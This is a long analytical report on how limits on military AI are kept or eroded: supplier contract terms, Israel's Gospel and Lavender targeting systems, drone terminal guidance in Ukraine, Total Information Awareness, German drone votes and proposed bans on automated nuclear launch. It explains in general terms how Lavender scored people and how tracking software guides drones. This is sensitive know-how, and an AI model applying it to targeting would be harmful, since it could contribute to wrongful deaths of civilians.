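Companies can still decline to sell, negotiate terms before signing, and train their models to refuse some tasks. But since September, a company that insists on a limit risks being excluded from its customers' products as well as losing its own contract. Anthropic told the courts that the designation could cost it billions of dollars. A smaller supplier might not survive such a loss, and would probably accept "all lawful uses" without arguing publicly. If the full D.C. Circuit adopted Henderson's reading, suppliers could again openly refuse a use without being designated a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law, but the memorandum would still direct agencies to avoid them.

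Google openly revised its pledge on weapons in 2025. OpenAI's revision of its military ban was also public, since anyone could compare the two policies, but the company did not draw attention to the deletion. Microsoft had not publicly changed its limit on surveillance, but if The Guardian's account is right, Unit 8200 exceeded that limit until Microsoft enforced it.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but public records cannot show whether the military stayed within them. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic could not have checked compliance because it could not see the prompts. Outsiders cannot check compliance with OpenAI's 2026 terms either, and OpenAI's staff are unlikely to be free to publish whatever they can see in the cloud.

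## Limits in wartime: Israel's targeting systems and Ukraine's drones

Armed forces at war can relax a limit in practice long before they change the written rule. Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza a person still had to approve every target, but that the check before approval was cut to about 20 seconds for some targets. In Ukraine, jamming breaks the radio link between pilots and drones, which gives both sides a strong reason to let software finish an attack and some reason to let it choose the target.

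Outsiders have far fewer procurement records for these systems than for Project Maven or the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The paper *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information on Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. A military data-science team trained Lavender, so there may never have been a supplier's contract to publish. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, according to CSIS, and the purchase record for one type would reveal little about the software on the others.

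### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures for attack. The Israeli military has publicly praised it. On 2 November 2023, less than a month into the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel, a military spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reports the statement and draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. A senior intelligence official added that the Gospel's targets allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants.

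The Israeli army set up a division in 2019 to produce targets with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but in the 2021 fighting the new "machine" created 100 a day. One member of the division said staff worked from a checklist and felt judged by how many targets they produced. A person looked at each target before an attack but, according to a former officer, did not need to spend long on it.

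Kochavi's comparison implies a 700-fold increase in the supply of targets. The number Israel struck rose much less, as the investigation's totals for five operations show.

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

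The air force's ability to keep bombing may be the more important change. Intelligence sources said it had run out of targets with military value in 2014 and 2021. By mid-December 2023 it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and was still bombing.

Commanders had also widened the definition of a target, so software was not the only reason for the number of targets. About half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which sources said Israel attacked to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The totals do not show how many of the targets came from the Gospel.

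Politicians also wanted more targets hit. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats a Yedioth Ahronoth newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. The essay is a polemic against the war, but the anecdote fits what officers have said about the demand for targets.

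### Lavender, from a score to a strike

Lavender marks people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), another investigation with Local Call, revealed the system using accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets during the war. They said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

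In Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the method, which is called positive-unlabelled learning because the developers have some confirmed militants to learn from and no labels for anyone else. The software looks for statistical patterns that the confirmed militants share in data such as phone records, movements and payments, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of useful clues for such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

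According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked people who resembled militants for innocent reasons: police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the software learned to treat some civilian habits as signs of militancy.

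The army set a threshold score, and everyone above it became a potential target. An officer then checked that the marked person was a man, often by listening to his voice, because neither group has women in its armed wing. Other software linked him to a family home, and a tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted an officer when the man went inside. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Staff compared the number of civilians likely to die with a fixed allowance, which in the first weeks was 15 or 20 for a junior militant, according to two sources. If the number was within the allowance, the air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb because guided ones were scarce.

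Errors at separate steps compound. Suppose that nine in ten marked men were militants and, as a purely hypothetical figure, that nine in ten were still at home when the bomb fell. Only about 81 percent of strikes would then have hit a house with a militant target inside. How often targets were actually absent is unknown, but the officers said that on several occasions a bomb hit a house without the target inside because nobody had checked in real time.

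### What the best-known figures measure

The investigation's most quoted figures are 37,000 people marked as potential targets, a 10 percent error rate and 20 seconds of review. Four of the six officers supported the figure of 37,000, which is the number of people marked at Lavender's peak, not the number attacked. It changed whenever someone moved the threshold for marking someone.

The error rate came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen targets, about two weeks into the war. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so the sample's size matters less than what the checkers counted as correct. The investigation first describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, and later as membership in the armed wing. If any affiliation was enough to pass, more than a tenth of the people marked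 could have been civilians.

The result also held only for the threshold in use at the time. In an invented example, a high threshold marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are militants. Lowering it adds another 1,000 who resemble known militants less closely, and only 600 of them are militants. The error rate for the whole list rises from 10 to 25 percent, although the software has not changed. A senior officer called B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets.

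B. also gave the 20-second figure. He said he checked dozens of targets a day and had "zero added value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval. But 50 checks of 20 seconds take less than 17 minutes, so lack of time cannot fully explain why they were so short, even if he had other work to do on each strike. Another officer said they were short because the army did not think a junior militant was worth an analyst's time and was willing to accept the mistakes.

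The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. The investigation dates the general approval to rely on Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would mean it was nearly over when the approval came. The sources said that by the spring of 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure.

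### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It said the "system" in question was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. The IDF also said, without quoting its directives, that they require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

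Israel's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results, set a threshold, and had already used the software in the 2021 fighting. Israeli media reported on the talk at the time, and +972 Magazine later obtained the slides and footage of the lecture.

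The lecture does not show that officers skipped the independent examination in 2023, and the speaker stressed that people made the decisions. A database can contain a score for each person, so the IDF and the officers may be describing the same software and disagreeing mainly about how people used it. The evidence about its use consists of the officers' testimony and the IDF's official denial.

### Evidence since 2024

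Many later publications discuss Lavender, but fewer contain new evidence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warned in mid-2024 that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but said the number of strikes made it more likely that people had not thoroughly analysed every target. Woodcock and Rehak argued in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender violated the laws of war, but Rehak's account of the data behind it relies partly on the earlier journalism.

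A separate NZ Herald report also describes Lavender as producing a percentage score, which is further evidence against the "simply a database" description. According to that report, some officers had long worried that the technology hid flaws, and reports to senior leaders did not show how analysts or software had produced the intelligence. A general who cannot tell which claims came from software has no reason to order extra checks on them. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) found that target officers apparently accepted a probability of 80 percent. If that was a minimum and the scores were accurate, up to a fifth of the targets would have been mistakes.

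In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data that the IDF had accidentally left in the source code of its public evacuation website. The data related to tracking people's movement through Gaza and projecting how many civilians an attack in a given area would harm. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools, including some for purposes other than choosing targets, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The website data is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview, but it does not show how long officers spent reviewing a name from Lavender.

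In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, presented interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say that they had already published some of the testimony in news reports. Yuval Abraham also wrote the 2024 Lavender investigation, so the film adds witnesses but does not independently confirm that investigation's findings. The IDF rejected the allegations and objected that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports that the IDF issued a longer rebuttal three weeks later, again denying that it lets AI select targets.

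### How an approval can outlast the review behind it

Before the war, an officer who wanted to put a person on the target list had to follow a process the army called incrimination. The officer cross-checked evidence that the person was a senior militant and found out where he lived and when he was at home. This was slow, but the list contained only a few dozen names.

After 7 October 2023, the Israeli army decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing could be a target, regardless of rank. B. said that officers at first checked Lavender's output for errors, but once it seemed to be right most of the time, they checked only the target's sex. A person still approved each strike, so asking only whether a human was involved would not have revealed that the checks had been reduced.

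The IDF requires an independent examination, which is better than requiring only approval, because an officer who looks only at the software's output has not examined anything independently. The requirement would be harder to evade if it also set a minimum, such as one piece of evidence that did not come from the software.

The fixed allowance for civilian deaths removed another point at which someone would have had to use judgement. In the American campaign against the Islamic State group, General Peter Gersten said that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The Israeli procedure, as the officers describe it, let strikes with a similar expected toll go ahead without such permission.

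B. defended the software on one point, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, and testing it would require knowing the error rate of human analysts working in the same conditions. But a more accurate system can still cause more wrongful deaths if it leads to many more attacks. If an army goes from 200 strikes with a 10 percent error rate to 5,000 strikes with a 5 percent error rate, it hits 250 wrong targets instead of 20.

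Perfect identification would not have spared most of the civilians either. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten other people, usually women and children. Senior officers had decided to attack men at home and accept those deaths, and RUSI's analysis rightly attributes such results to human choices. Lavender supplied enough names to carry out the policy on a large scale. It became more autonomous in practice when officers began treating its output as an order, which required no change to the code. The same could happen with the American software used in the Iran campaign.

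### Why drone crews want software to finish the attack

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A typical strike still needs three to six people, even when only one small drone hits the target. A pilot steers by live video from the drone, others watch for jamming and prepare the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

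Besides jamming, a hill or the curve of the Earth can cut the pilot's radio link. The risk often grows in the last seconds of flight, when the drone drops low and the ground blocks its signal. If the link is lost, a drone guided only by its pilot will probably miss.

Terminal guidance automates this last stretch. While the video is still clear, the pilot places a marker on a target such as a truck. The software records what that patch of the image looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone can then reach the truck without a link. The software does not need to identify the object it is tracking, so it will also follow an ambulance if the pilot marks one. Smoke can make it lose the target, and a similar vehicle passing close by can confuse it. Once the link has gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears.

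Target recognition is a different function, in which software trained on labelled pictures finds and classifies objects by itself. It may outline three vehicles on the screen for the pilot to choose from, or it may select one on its own.

| Function | Who chooses the target | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot guidance | The pilot | The drone usually misses or crashes |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot | The drone continues to the marked target |
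| Recognition with approval | The pilot, from objects the software has found | The drone can continue only if the pilot has already chosen |
| Machine selection | The software | The drone keeps searching and attacks what it recognises |

Under the American definitions, a drone is an autonomous weapon only if it selects targets itself. But a drone with good recognition software and terminal guidance already has most of what it needs to do that. The remaining difference may be a setting that makes it wait for the pilot.

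### Fielded functions and advertised ones

CSIS reports that target recognition and navigation aids were routine in Ukraine by mid-2026, though it does not say how many drones had them. It also says that, despite the marketing, nobody had fielded a drone that could do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. A drone that flies a route planned by its crew and then picks a vehicle at the end of it would not meet that description, but it would still be selecting its own target. The CSIS assessment therefore neither rules out nor confirms that drones in Ukraine have selected their own targets.

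Advertised hit rates for terminal guidance can leave out drones lost before their pilots mark a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 this way, and hits with 48 of the other 60, the maker can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 80 percent, although fewer than half of the drones launched hit anything. A fair comparison with ordinary drones would count every launch for both and use equally experienced crews in similar jamming. Even then, a high hit rate would not show who had chosen the targets.

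CSIS thinks Russia has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone. It calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later writes that Russia is already fielding such systems, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy. It does not cite an examination of a recovered V2U to support either description.

Wreckage could help establish whether a drone's software chose its target. A camera and a powerful processor would suggest that the drone could recognise targets. The lack of any receiver for a pilot's commands would be stronger evidence, because nobody could have chosen the target in flight, though the crew might have entered fixed coordinates before launch. Investigators would need the flight logs or the program itself to show that the software chose the target.

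Russia launched about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles. This heavy use is poor evidence of autonomy, because a drone of this type can simply fly to a location that its crew chose beforehand.

Ukraine has also automated work above the level of the individual drone. Its battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. Its developers added each feature to meet soldiers' needs, and it now helps to identify friendly forces, keeps drones out of one another's way and streams live video with AI analysis. CSIS praises this approach, with some justification, but it also means Delta probably never had an initial official remit against which to measure its growth.

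### Too many targets and too few links

The officers who checked Lavender's names had a working connection and could have looked at the evidence for longer, whereas a Ukrainian pilot whose screen goes blank cannot keep looking at the target. The officers faced demands for more targets, and B. said that superiors shouted at them to bring some. Lavender took over an early step, deciding who might be a target, while terminal guidance takes over the last step, after a person has chosen the target.

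Jamming by itself mainly justifies terminal guidance, which is software that keeps a drone on a target the pilot has already chosen. Terminal guidance saves very little labour, because a pilot still has to fly each drone to the area and find a target. An army short of pilots therefore has a reason to want software that also selects targets, even where the radio works.

The limit on a drone is easier to enforce than a requirement that an intelligence officer think about each name on a list, because inspectors can test the drone and have no comparable test for whether the officer is thinking. Engineers can program the drone to crash harmlessly if it loses contact before the pilot has marked a target, and inspectors can check that it does so by switching on a jammer at a firing range.

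The officers said a person still approved each Israeli strike, so that limit held, but only in the narrowest sense. The IDF also had a stricter rule requiring an independent examination of every target, which it probably broke early in the war without openly revising it. Several officers described the change in detail, and the IDF weakened its denial by saying it did not use a kind of software that one of its commanders had presented in public. Confirming the breach would require the directives and the approval records. Public records don't show whether Ukrainian and Russian crews still choose every target. Software that recognises targets could break a rule requiring crews to make that choice, though terminal guidance would not.

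## Limits set by legislatures: data mining, German drones and nuclear launch

If the Israeli officers' accounts are right, their army relaxed its checks on targets without any public vote. A legislature can make a limit harder to relax by refusing to pay for a capability or by requiring a vote before a ministry buys or uses one. In 2003 the US Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching personal records. Germany's parliament kept the country's drones unarmed for years and now votes on each large drone contract. The US Senate is considering a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

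These limits have faced very different amounts of pressure. A ban tests a legislature's power better when agencies badly want to do what it forbids than when nobody is trying to do it.

### Total Information Awareness

John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser, proposed the program a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He took it to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which soon hired him to run it. Terrorists preparing an attack have to rent cars, buy plane tickets and apply for visas, and Poindexter wanted software that could find suspicious combinations of such acts in government and commercial databases. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that the software would have searched everyone's transactions for patterns and then identified individuals. Investigators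 more often start with a suspect and then look for records.

The program's managers knew this would threaten privacy and funded research on reducing the threat. One planned device, a "privacy appliance", would have stood between the analyst and the data. An analyst could have learned that a pattern existed without seeing any names, and would have needed authorisation to see them. The device would also have kept a tamper-proof log of searches.

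The program was officially research, but it was already moving into operational use. Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) reports that DARPA set up a secure network where intelligence agencies could try the new tools on real data. The network grew from seven users to 250 in its first year and had 320 by August 2003. A Pentagon task force used the network to find links between detainees in interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay, then used the results in further interrogations. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (March 2003) had suggested that Congress might monitor DARPA's work with such future users.

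By then newspapers had made the program notorious, partly because of Poindexter's role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Congress began with a fairly mild limit. In January 2003 it barred spending on deploying the program inside the United States but allowed the research to continue, according to The IT Law Wiki. It also demanded a report within 90 days, which DARPA (2003) delivered in May after renaming the program "Terrorism Information Awareness".

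### What the 2003 law banned and what it allowed

In September Congress went much further. Section 8131, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), said that no money from that "or any other Act may be obligated for the Terrorism Information Awareness Program". The ban also covered any successor program anywhere in the federal government and the individual components DARPA had developed. On its own, it would have stopped an agency from continuing the work under another name.

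But the same sentence exempted a program for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress described only in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy those tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. This restriction covered deployment and implementation, but not research or testing.

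The negotiators also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately. They did not regard four of the office's projects, including two on war-gaming, as part of the banned program, and they let the agency keep them.

*TIA Lives On* (Harris, 2006) reported, from documents and unnamed sources, that two of TIA's most important components moved to a research unit at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters. One was the prototype system that tied the tools together, which a consulting firm was building under a $19 million contract. The other was meant to help analysts anticipate attacks. PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games* lists their new names as Basketball and Topsail. The test network also moved and was renamed, and by December 2004 the NSA had at least 15 connections to it.

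Government Executive reported that the new managers dropped the privacy research and the plan for audit trails. The National Research Council judged that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions and cut off the money for protecting privacy.

Many publications repeated the story of the transfer without adding much evidence. The council's account cites Harris, who also wrote the Government Executive article. His reporting is still credible because it names specific contracts and the law had openly authorised a program of this general kind.

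The agencies probably did not defy Congress, because they appear to have used an exception that Congress wrote for them. Members with access to the annex could find out what it covered, but the public could not. Even Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, was still questioning intelligence chiefs about the project at a 2006 hearing, Democracy Now! reported.

There is less evidence about whether agencies used the tools on Americans. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, thought the NSA could plausibly have used them in its domestic eavesdropping program but did not know whether it had. When NSA researchers tried some early versions on their own data, the software crashed. Schneier's *Total Information Awareness Is Back* describes a later system, Tangram, which intelligence officials were testing partly on data that might include information about US citizens. The 2003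 restriction covered only deployment, so it might not have prevented such a test.

The law ended the public program, but the agencies still wanted these tools and the work continued. Congress might have kept more control by leaving the research at DARPA and requiring audit trails as a condition of funding. Opponents of the program could fairly reply that conditions on research would have come too late for a system already in use on detainees.

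### Germany's unarmed drones

Germany leases Israeli-made Heron TP drones through Airbus. Parliament approved them in 2018 for reconnaissance only, and the Social Democrats, then the junior party in Angela Merkel's government, blocked a plan to arm them, according to AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022). In December 2020 the party again refused to support arming them, saying the country had not debated the matter enough.

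In *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, its December 2022 answer to a parliamentary question, the German government confirmed that all the leased drones were designed to carry weapons. So Germany's limit depended on not buying missiles, and the defence ministry needed parliament's consent to buy them.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the politics of arming the drones, and by then the Social Democrats led the government. On 6 April, parliament's budget committee approved about €150 million to arm them, Jennings (2022) reported. The money would pay for 80 missiles for possible use in combat and 60 for training, according to Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022). A draft resolution before the committee allowed armed drones in combat only with parliament's explicit approval.

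Speaking for the Christian Democrats, now in opposition, Frei (2022) welcomed the missiles in *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig* but called the terms a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces. He had a point, since German law already requires parliament to approve armed missions abroad. The extra condition could still be useful, because it would make members vote specifically on armed drones instead of approving them unnoticed within a larger mission.

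The next such vote will probably concern the Eurodrone, a larger European aircraft due to replace the Heron TP. It is designed to be able to carry weapons, and in 2022 the government expected to ask parliament to approve weapons for it in 2027 or 2028.

### A vote on each large contract

The budget committee's power comes from a rule that the government must submit every defence contract above €25 million to it before signing. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, a committee agenda, lists each contract as a separate item, names the equipment, and assigns a member from each party, including the opposition parties, to report on it. The ministry therefore cannot add missiles to an unarmed drone without describing them as missiles, or in similar terms, to opposition members. The public learns less, because the agenda is open but the government restricts access to at least some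 of the papers behind it.

The US Congress has no comparable rule. It votes on budget lines, so the Pentagon could raise the ceiling of the Maven contract in 2025 without a separate vote.

The German rule creates a lot of work. When the committee approved the Arrow air-defence system, the defence ministry had already submitted 40 such contracts that year, worth more than €26 billion, according to the ministry (BMVg) announcement *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. Members can hardly study that many weapons closely, and some of the votes are probably routine.

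In February 2026 the committee had to decide whether to approve loitering munitions for a German brigade in Lithuania. The ministry wanted to start by ordering about €269 million worth from each of two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. DroneXL (2026) reported that procurement papers seen by the Financial Times included options that could raise the total to €4.3 billion. A single vote could therefore have approved eight times the initial sum. The ministry planned to buy tens of thousands of the munitions in all, according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa.

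The committee approved the first orders but capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything beyond that, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). DroneXL (2026) instead describes a combined threshold of €2 billion. The difference would matter if the ministry favored one supplier, because orders of €1.5 billion from Stark and €300 million from Helsing would exceed Stark's cap but not the combined one. The newspaper junge Welt also reports separate caps, so that version is more likely to be right. Either way, the ministry can spend nearly four times the initial sum before it needs another vote, although it must report its spending to parliament in the meantime.

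The cap limits spending, and the committee's reported reasons for it have little to do with autonomy. According to junge Welt, the committee did not want to be committed to today's best drone model because the technology is changing so fast that it could be obsolete within months. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that some Green members also objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, and calls the arrangement "control-by-instalment". The committee later approved a third supplier, Rheinmetall, as Particle.news' *Germany Approves Rheinmetall Loitering Munitions for Bundeswehr Brigade in Lithuania* reports, apparently with similar limits.

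None of the reported conditions governs how the munitions choose their targets. If a supplier sent an update that let them search for vehicles on their own, and the update was free or cost less than €25 million, the committee would have no contract to vote on. The committee could close this gap by requiring the ministry to report any change in what the operator has to approve, regardless of cost.

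The German government has promised not to buy fully autonomous weapons, which it defined in its 2022 answer as weapons completely removed from human control. That promise arguably doesn't cover a munition that chooses which truck to attack inside an area chosen by an officer, though such a munition would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. In the same answer, the government said that Germany intends to acquire weapons with "autonomous functions".

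Parliament's limit on arming the Heron TP restrained people who wanted to arm it. The Christian Democrats favoured armed drones while they were the larger party in government, but they could not get them until the Social Democrats changed their minds. There has been no similar dispute over the software in loitering munitions.

### Human control of nuclear launch

No recent American administration has publicly proposed to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but several official texts say that people must stay in control. The Biden administration promised this in its 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping of China made a similar statement after meeting in Peru in November 2024, and a month later Congress added this policy to the defence act for fiscal 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go further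 and create a prohibition.

| Text | What must stay under human control | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Any later administration |
| 2024 US–China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Either government |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | The carrying out of the president's decision, which AI should not compromise | Congress |
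| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Congress, if the draft becomes law |

The posture review contains the broadest commitment of the three texts and is the easiest to change. It covers actions that inform the president's decision, which could include the warning that an attack is under way. The joint statement has no means of verification, and neither government has opened its launch procedures to the other. The 2025 act is a law, but the passage on AI only declares a policy and sets no penalty.

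The draft ban has support from both parties. Three Democrats and a Republican sought a similar ban in 2023, and this year the committee's Republican majority accepted language that came largely from senior Democrats, according to the Arms Control Association. Such easy agreement suggests the ban would not stop anything the Pentagon currently wants to do.

But a motion to bring the bill containing it to the Senate floor failed on a vote of 50 to 46, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending. Such motions usually need 60 votes, which is presumably why it failed. BillTrack50 (2026) records that senators withdrew the motion on 23 July. Negotiators from the two chambers may work from the committee's text without a Senate debate. As of early December, they had not published an agreed version.

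### What the draft prohibition covers

The draft, as published by Bill Sponsor, would forbid the defence secretary to use AI or autonomy for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It defines autonomy broadly enough to include a simple automatic trigger with no AI. The ban applies even to weapons that the draft exempts from its other rules, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles.

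Other parts of the text make the ban less certain. The ban applies "except as may be provided in another statute". It binds the secretary but does not mention the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, so a president who asked an AI model whether to launch would not clearly violate it.

The section also applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in "lethal targeting engagements", such as software that helps confirm a target. It probably does not cover a system that detects enemy missile launches. Under another clause, nothing in the section should prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war, which is when a nuclear decision would arise. Lawyers would probably not read that clause as cancelling the ban, since that would make the ban pointless, but the drafters could have avoided the doubt by exempting the nuclear provision from it.

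The committee also describes the whole section as "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature", but sets no end date or test of maturity. Temporary rules may suit drone testing, but they are an odd fit for a ban on automatic nuclear launch, since many people's main objection to such launches would remain even if the technology improved.

### Warning, targeting and advice

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons relies on other people and machines for nearly all his information. Sensors detect what may be an attack, computers and officers interpret the signals, planners have prepared lists of targets, and advisers present a few options. A ban on AI in only the final decision would still allow it at every earlier step.

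Warning may be the most dangerous of these uses because software has no recordings of a real nuclear attack to learn from. A program that checked the sensors once a minute and wrongly reported an attack only once in a million checks would still raise a false alarm about every two years. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. An officer with a more reliable system might be less willing to doubt it, as the Patriot crews were in 2003.

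The committee did not adopt a stricter proposal on targeting from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association. Planners who used AI to choose targets in peacetime would have months to check its work. If they used it to revise the options during an attack, the president might have to choose within minutes from a list that nobody had checked.

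A complete ban on AI in these earlier steps would also have drawbacks. Computers have processed warning data for decades, and better software might recognise a false alarm sooner or give a president more time to think. Congress could allow such uses but require at least one source of warning that does not depend on AI. It could also require advisers to tell the president which parts of their advice came from software. Both requirements would let AI help while making human control more than a formality.

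### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union once built a system much closer to automatic launch. Perimeter went on duty in 1985 to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders would have activated it in a crisis. It would then have checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for contact with the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority to launch would have passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could have fired rockets that flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

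Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. According to Hoffman, the officers in the bunker made the final decision, and Soviet leaders had considered and rejected a fully automatic design. Others have described the system as able to launch without the officers. Outsiders have never inspected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

Even if officers made the final decision, they would have known very little, because they would have been underground, out of contact with their superiors, and relying mainly on the machine's readings. This would still count as human control under most of the texts in the table, because a person would have made the decision.

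A serious argument for Perimeter was that leaders who were sure of retaliation would have less reason to launch at the first warning, which might be false. Some Americans have found it persuasive too. In 2019 two specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, wrote that the United States needed an automated response system based on AI because new weapons were leaving presidents too little time. A legal ban on automated launch could therefore become useful later, even if no official wants such a system today.

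### How the legislative limits fared

The ban on Total Information Awareness stopped the DARPA program, but much of its work continued under an exception. Congress had published the exception but not its details. Outsiders cannot tell from public records whether the agencies obeyed the restriction on using the tools against Americans.

Germany's limit on arming the Heron TP held from 2018 until parliament openly revised it in 2022. The caps on the loitering munitions appear to have held since February 2026, but the ministry has had little time to reach them. The government's rejection of fully autonomous weapons is hard to check while its definition excludes so little.

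Nothing public suggests that the United States or China has let a machine decide on nuclear use, but launch procedures are too secret for outsiders to confirm that either country has kept its promise. If they have, it is probably because their leaders want to keep the decision for themselves, since the texts now in force could do little to stop them from handing it to a machine. The Senate's prohibition is not law, so it has no outcome to assess yet.

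## Testers, auditors and requirements boards

A legislature can enforce a limit on a weapon only if someone tells it that the weapon has changed. In the United States, those best placed to do that have been a board of senior officers who approved requirements, an independent test office inside the Pentagon, and government auditors. In 2025 the Pentagon ended most of the board's approvals and cut the test office's civilian posts by three-quarters.

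Few people can detect a change, report it outside the program and stop it. An engineer who installs an update knows what it does but may have nobody outside the program to tell. GAO can tell Congress and the public but cannot halt a program. The defence secretary can halt almost any program, but he has to know about the problem first.

### The old requirements process

For 22 years the Pentagon set requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform* describes it as the formal process for defining what a program had to deliver and how to evaluate it. A service that wanted a new weapon first described the gap it needed to fill, then wrote more detailed documents as the design took shape. Those documents set performance thresholds, the minimum the buyer would accept, such as detecting a tank at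 four kilometres nine times out of ten.

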